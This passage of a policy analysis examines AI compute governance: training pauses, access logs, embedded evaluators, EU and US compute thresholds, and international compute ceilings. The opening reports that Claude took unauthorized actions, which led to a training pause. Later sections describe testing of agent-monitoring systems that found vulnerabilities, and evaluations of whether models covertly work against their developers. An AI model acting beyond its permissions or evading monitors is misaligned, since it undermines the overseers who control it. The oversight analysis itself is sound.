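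Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. Anthropic stopped external cyber tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some tasks still needed a manual review or a better monitor. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where its models run.

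The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused again in September, stopping training of its latest models, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

None of these pauses changed how many chips the companies had. Suppose a two-week pause covered a quarter of a developer's research compute. If the chips stood idle, the developer would lose about 1% of its research compute for the year (0.25 × 14/365). If it moved them to other work, it would lose no compute, and satellite images of the data centres would look the same. The pause could still have a large effect on a particular model, because a paused run produces nothing however many chips are available.

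When forecasting a developer's next release, it makes sense to leave out paused chips that cannot be used for that model. An analyst should still count those chips when judging what the company's leaders could do in an emergency, because the leaders who imposed the pause can end it. A restriction that only a court or another outside body could lift would reduce the leaders' power much more.

### Whether compute still shows whom to watch

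Defenders of compute as a measure are largely right that it narrows the search for groups that could misuse a frontier model from thousands of organisations to a handful, because training one still takes an enormous number of chips. The exceptions are groups that steal a model and governments that take over a developer.

But using compute to narrow down the firms that matter is less useful as fewer firms remain at the frontier. When only five well-known firms can train the best models, anyone can list them without counting chips. Compute is then more useful for noticing a sixth, such as a new project quietly renting capacity from several cloud companies.

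Measures of compute also don't show who holds power within a firm. An engineer who can alter a model and a chief executive who can order a training run both have power without owning any chips. The Herfindahl index for the five developers' compute is about 2,200, and it would be the same whether one person or a thousand people controlled each developer's chips. A fairly even distribution of chips among firms could therefore give false reassurance. If each of the five firms answered to one person, five people would control most frontier AI, and a larger firm with strong internal checks might be less dangerous than that.

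### Access logs and reports on internal use

Access logs can show what a chip count misses. A useful log would record who used an unreleased model, how much compute they used and whether the model's safeguards were on. It would also record who copied the weights, changed the training data or approved a run. The 350,000 agents in the earlier example, each writing 35 tokens a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day, which should stand out in any log that lists use by person or project. A few thousand dollars' worth of tokens would not stand out, so reviewers also need to look at what people ask the strongest models to do.

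Logs are weak evidence if the people they record can edit them or turn them off. It would help if the board or an outside body held a copy that the group cannot alter, and if someone tested the monitoring itself. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic now monitors most of its internal use of frontier agents, and in August it was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Deliberate misuse by someone with administrator rights is harder to prevent than such accidents.

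Developers can also publish reports on internal use, but the value of these reports depends on their evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic based part of its case about automated research on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey's small sample, broad questions and framing made it poor evidence of risk. A report based on logs would avoid some of these problems, but to help an analyst judge power, it would also have to include how many people can use the strongest model, what share of the compute they use and who can make exceptions to the rules. METR reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's August report in November, so at least this developer's claims now receive repeated outside scrutiny.

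### Evaluators inside the firms

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with much of the access an employee has. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. Later that month, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI joined both companies in a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. This pledge is weaker because an outside auditor need not have an employee's access.

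Anthropic was the first to act. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, but acknowledges that there are no standards yet for access or reporting and no settled funding system. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

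The right to publish was harder to settle. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, although both had endorsed editorial independence in September. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

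Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms of the arrangement, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, which also places six people inside OpenAI, for four months.

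| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack, according to a critic |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages it | OpenAI approves staff in advance or has to be told |
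| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

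The terms on which evaluators can talk to staff matter a lot for judging power inside a firm, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a colleague has bypassed the rules. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Staff may also be afraid to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

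The four evaluators' assignments described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also don't include finding out which people can use the strongest model for their own purposes. The work covers training, monitoring and alignment tests, and the article says Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo might discover a loyalty that a rogue engineer had inserted, but it could miss one that OpenAI's leaders had ordered, because a model that served them would be following its developer's intentions. METR's agreement with Anthropic is better suited to finding out who can use a model this way, because it lets METR publish findings about the company's practices as well as its models.

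Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to publish the details of training and compute that an analyst most wants. Clubic reports that Anthropic regards these details as trade secrets, so the public may get a conclusion about risk without the figures behind it. Developers also still choose their own evaluators, and under the voluntary arrangements of 2026, a developer dissatisfied with its evaluator can look for another. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a legal framework with a rating and assignment system that would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. Apollo plans two public reports on its work at OpenAI, and if its four-month pilot began with the announcement, it will run until about March 2027.

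## Setting a legal threshold when few developers are left

Embedded evaluators work inside companies that agreed to admit them. A law that requires such scrutiny must define which models or developers it covers. Several laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply.

A legal compute threshold is meant to select models for scrutiny before anyone knows what they can do. A developer can estimate a training run's compute while planning it, but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a two-stage system in which governments use compute to choose models for testing, then restrict a model only if the tests show a danger. The threshold therefore has to include nearly all dangerous models, but it can include harmless ones too, as long as testing remains affordable.

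### The rules and their status

The EU's AI Act uses two training-compute thresholds. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate text, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as a general-purpose model, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Its provider must keep technical documentation and follow copyright rules. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls between the two thresholds.

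The Act treats 10²⁵ only as a presumption, so mistakes can be corrected in both directions. A provider can contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, according to the guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025).

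The EU's compute count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which Epoch AI's usual estimates leave out. Providers must notify the Commission once they know a model will cross the threshold, so they need to forecast its compute as well as measure the final total. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discuss how certain a developer should be that a run will cross the threshold before the duty to notify begins. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information or access to a model, require safeguards and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

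The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't reopen the whole law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. An internal note from early 2026 made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

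The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems and left the core requirements unchanged, according to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force. A delegated act could change it at fairly short notice, so anyone applying the figure should check the current text.

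The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with their security measures and test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, questioning whether regulation should depend on the amount of computation or on a system's actual risks.

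A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which again sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. Every developer above the threshold has some duties, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a full safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's frontier law also have revenue tests. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the California and New York laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

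### The defence and the attack

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best initial filter. It is related to capability, easy to calculate and known before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets. Training with more compute also costs more, so a threshold exempts small developers who could not afford to comply. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, and conclude that regulators should use it to decide which models to scrutinize, but generally not which safeguards those models ultimately need.

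The Institute for Law and AI makes a similar case in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, with more emphasis on unexpected jumps in ability. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and the ability improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A law that applied only after a developer demonstrated a dangerous ability could take effect too late. The article adds that courts could use training compute even without a threshold, for example as evidence in a negligence case that harm was foreseeable.

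The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds as shortsighted in 2024. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that much of a model's capability depends on how people use it after training. Heim and Koessler reply that she raises relevant problems but misjudges what the thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. A loose relationship between compute and risk may be good enough if a threshold only selects models for testing.

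Whether it is good enough depends on which models it misclassifies. The table compares four models with the two thresholds. The figure for Llama 3 405B is an estimate by Austria's regulator, as reported in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro covers only pre-training.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
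| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3% short | No |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | Probably less than V4-Pro | Probably not | No |

The two older models are clearly above the EU's threshold, but the two newer ones are much more capable. GLM-5.2 also did better than V4-Pro on AISI's cyber tests. This supports Hooker's argument, because the threshold covers outdated models and may exclude efficient new ones.

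Whether V4-Pro exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold depends on what the regulator counts. It is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP short, but four reinforcement learning runs like the earlier example, at 7.8 × 10²² FLOP each, would put it over. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models to build V4, so V4-Pro probably exceeds the threshold under the EU's broad count.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. In 2024 this made little difference, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to a language model's total compute. Reasoning training has since made the advice outdated. Grok 4's post-training alone reportedly took about 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold.

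The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold looks worse on this evidence. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, or less than about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold would have missed them, unless the estimate for GPT-4 is much too low or the law's broader count of compute added a great deal. Transformer suggested setting a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount expected for GPT-5. But GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, so a threshold based on that forecast could have missed GPT-5.

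Compute thresholds work better when they are set far below the leaders' compute. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability, so the models that fall below 10²⁵ FLOP seem to trail the leaders. A low threshold will still cover nearly every frontier developer, but it will also cover many models that turn out to be harmless.

It isn't obvious whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold over time. Heim and Koessler note that better methods are a reason to lower it, since developers can reach the same capability with less compute. But a regulator has reason to raise it if tests show that models just above it pose little risk, or if falling costs allow many small developers to cross it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly.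 That would remove the presumption from all four models in the table, unless post-training multiplied the newer models' compute totals about tenfold. The Commission would then have to rely more on designating individual models, but in its internal note it gave low priority to revising the criteria for systemic risk.

### When the leading developers are already known

Governments can identify developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic without measuring training compute. When five developers lead the field, a law can name them or apply to any company above a certain size, and a compute threshold no longer distinguishes among them.

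EU enforcement already partly works this way. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI urged regulators to focus on the few providers with the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Limited staff is one reason to do so. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is about seven per developer if it covers five developers, but less than one per model if 40 models exceed the threshold.

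Concentration also weakens the main argument for filtering models by compute, which is that testing every model would cost too much. Transformer warned that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many start-ups, but five developers that each spend billions of dollars on compute could afford it. A law that applies to the developer can also cover small distilled models and models for internal use, whatever their training compute.

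But many more developers are near the frontier than at it. On 29 August 2026 the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 AI companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests concerned copyright and transparency, not systemic risk, but they suggest how many companies a list of five would leave out.

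A newcomer could be missing from the regulator's records. Suppose a start-up with no products rents the first section's cluster of 20,000 H100s. It would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 195 days, using about 94 million chip-hours. That would cost about $190 million at $2 per chip-hour, or about $420 million at the $4.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX. Well-funded start-ups can raise that much before they have any customers. A list of known developers would omit this company and a revenue test would exempt it, but a compute threshold would apply.

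How a law combines the two tests therefore matters:

| Developer | Above the compute line? | Above the revenue line? | Covered if the law requires both | Covered if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up living on investment | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Large company with a small model | No | Yes | No | Yes, perhaps needlessly |
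| Small company with an efficient model | No | No | No | No |

California imposes its heaviest duties only on developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a start-up with a large training run but little revenue would have only the lighter duties. That protects small companies from paperwork, but a start-up that can spend $190 million on one training run can probably afford a safety framework. A small company with an efficient model can fall below both thresholds, so a law that required only one of them would miss it too. To cover that company, a law needs another route, such as the European Commission's power to designate models.

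A threshold also helps regulators find a newcomer only if someone reports the training run. Ansari points out that the EU, American and British approaches rely on developers' own figures, and none has an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies could help, because they already record chip-hours for billing. Under one proposal, they would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise an alert at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This would work less well when a developer owns its chips or rents from several companies.

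The revoked US order also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. Such reports can reveal a large project before training starts, but a cluster below the threshold can do the same amount of training if it runs for longer.

### Four possible triggers

A law could base its threshold on a fixed amount of compute, an amount relative to the current frontier, capability test results, or firm size.

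| Trigger | Cost | Timing | Ease of checking | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | Low | Before training | Easy for the developer, hard for outsiders | Includes outdated models and misses efficient ones |
| Compute relative to the frontier | Low for developers, higher for regulators | Before training, if the regulator publishes the line | Requires rivals' confidential totals | One very large run can raise the line for everyone |
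| Capability tests | High | After at least some training | Requires access to the model and agreed tests | Weak testing makes a model look safer than it is |
| Size of firm | Very low | At any time, usually from last year's accounts | Easy | Misses well-funded newcomers |

A legal threshold set relative to the largest training run would rise as compute grows, but it could exempt most developers if a few train much larger models than the rest. The EU's fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was about half of GPT-4's training compute. By late 2025, the largest runs had grown more than 50-fold, to roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, and the threshold was about 1% of their compute. If a law had instead set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run, it would have been roughly 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2025. Most leading models had not reached that level, so a few developers' very large runs would have exempted almost everyone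 else.

Using the median of the leading developers' best models would avoid this problem, but the regulator would need figures that the companies keep secret. A relative threshold also stops covering older models as the frontier advances, even though a model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as dangerous when a better one exists. This kind of threshold suits duties to discover new abilities at the frontier better than duties to contain known dangers.

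Capability tests come much closer than compute to measuring what the law is meant to address, but a developer may already be using a model internally, or a thief may have copied it, before testing is finished. The tests also need an agreed standard. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much additional harm a model could cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

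Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm, calculated by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They can produce a figure for cyber attacks, though many of their inputs are illustrative guesses. They conclude that there is too little evidence to set a defensible number for biology. A law that relied only on capability tests would therefore have no agreed trigger for biological risk, which is among the risks that most worry governments.

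Since the triggers err in different ways, combining them makes more sense than relying on any one. A size test can easily cover the known developers and all their models. The law can then require other developers to notify the regulator when they cross a low, fixed compute threshold, and use capability tests to determine what happens next. Transformer similarly suggested in 2024 requiring evaluations for models that exceed a compute threshold, a spending threshold or an equivalent level of capability.

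### Laws and the compute that runs models

None of these laws adds obligations when someone makes a model more capable by giving it more inference compute. Ansari found that the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's non-statutory code attach no obligations to inference. The survey does not cover the state laws, but California's threshold also counts only compute used for training and later changes to the model.

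Some rules apply to models in use. The provider of a model above the EU's threshold has to evaluate the model and report serious incidents. But a model below the threshold stays below it no matter how much inference compute it uses.

Ansari suggests that, with enough inference, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁶. Ord cites an estimate that ten times the inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times the training compute. Closing the hundredfold gap would then take between 100 and about 15,000 times the usual inference for each task, and the gains might level off before the gap closed. Few products could be sold at that cost, but someone who wanted only a few dangerous answers might still pay it.

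A duty on inference would be difficult to write. A training run is one large project with an identifiable developer, whereas inference consists of millions of small requests, and monitoring them intrudes on users' privacy. Ansari rates 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement and finds that 15 already have some technical basis in commercial products. None would be adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. These ratings rest largely on one researcher's judgement, although a second person rated seven of the methods and gave five the same rating.

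Concentration makes inference somewhat easier to regulate, because a few developers and cloud companies serve most requests to the leading closed models. They could report unusually heavy use by one customer, as they might report large training runs. Such a system would not cover open-weight models that people run on their own hardware. A more modest rule would require developers to test models with large inference budgets, since Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens in AISI's tests. Regulators could then learn what models can do with heavy inference, and would not have to monitor anyone's requests.

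### International limits that have to keep falling

Some researchers propose a compute limit that no developer may exceed. No international agreement of this kind exists. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU supports an initiative by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety, but the United States opposes international regulation.

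A ceiling must be more accurate than a filter. If a filter includes a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests. A ceiling set too low prohibits useful work, and one set too high permits the model it was supposed to prevent.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes how such an agreement might work. States would prohibit training above the ceiling and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres. They would track new chips, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let other states verify all of this. The agreement would succeed only if models below the ceiling stayed safe and if training a dangerous model still took a cluster large enough to be monitored.

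More efficient methods undermine both conditions. As the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, governments have to lower the ceiling to keep prohibiting such models. Eventually developers can train one on a cluster too small to monitor, and lowering the ceiling further has no effect because nobody can check whether they obey it.

The table shows how long this might take if a dangerous model needed 10²⁶ FLOP today. It assumes the unmonitored hardware runs for a year at 30% utilisation and uses the range of efficiency gains from the earlier section.

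| Efficiency gain per year | Until 100 H100s are enough | Until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 6× | 2.6 years | 5.2 years |
| 16× | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |

The shortest times are unlikely, because a 60-fold annual gain probably can't last for several years. The times could also be longer than the table shows if many new methods help mainly in large training runs, or if a model needs more memory than a small cluster has. But faster chips or better ways of training one model across many small clusters would shorten them.

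Governments can gain time by monitoring smaller clusters. Each tenfold cut in the permitted size adds about two years if the annual gain is threefold, but only seven months if it is 60-fold. Each cut also brings more universities and small companies under inspection. The falling ceiling would also prohibit more ordinary work. By the time 100 H100s were enough, it would be about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

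*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests using broad capability tests to decide when to lower a compute limit. If a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before, an expert panel would reduce the limit. This would base the changes on evidence, but the panel could act only after someone had shown that the more efficient method worked. The paper also calls for a substantial safety margin because capability tests are still imprecise.

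Restrictions on research could slow the decline but would be hard to enforce. Barnett suggests that governments track the relatively few people who can advance the frontier and interview them regularly about their work. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and tracking people would be much less useful if AI systems did the research.

A ceiling also has to work before anyone trains a dangerous model. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

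For now, concentration makes a ceiling more practical, because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI compute. Barnett thinks the spread of untracked chips is hard to undo and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and therefore recommends that governments prepare while most of the hardware is still easy to find. Tracking chips now would keep a ceiling possible without committing anyone to impose one. Restricting research now would have much greater drawbacks, because it would give up useful advances to preserve an option that governments may never use.
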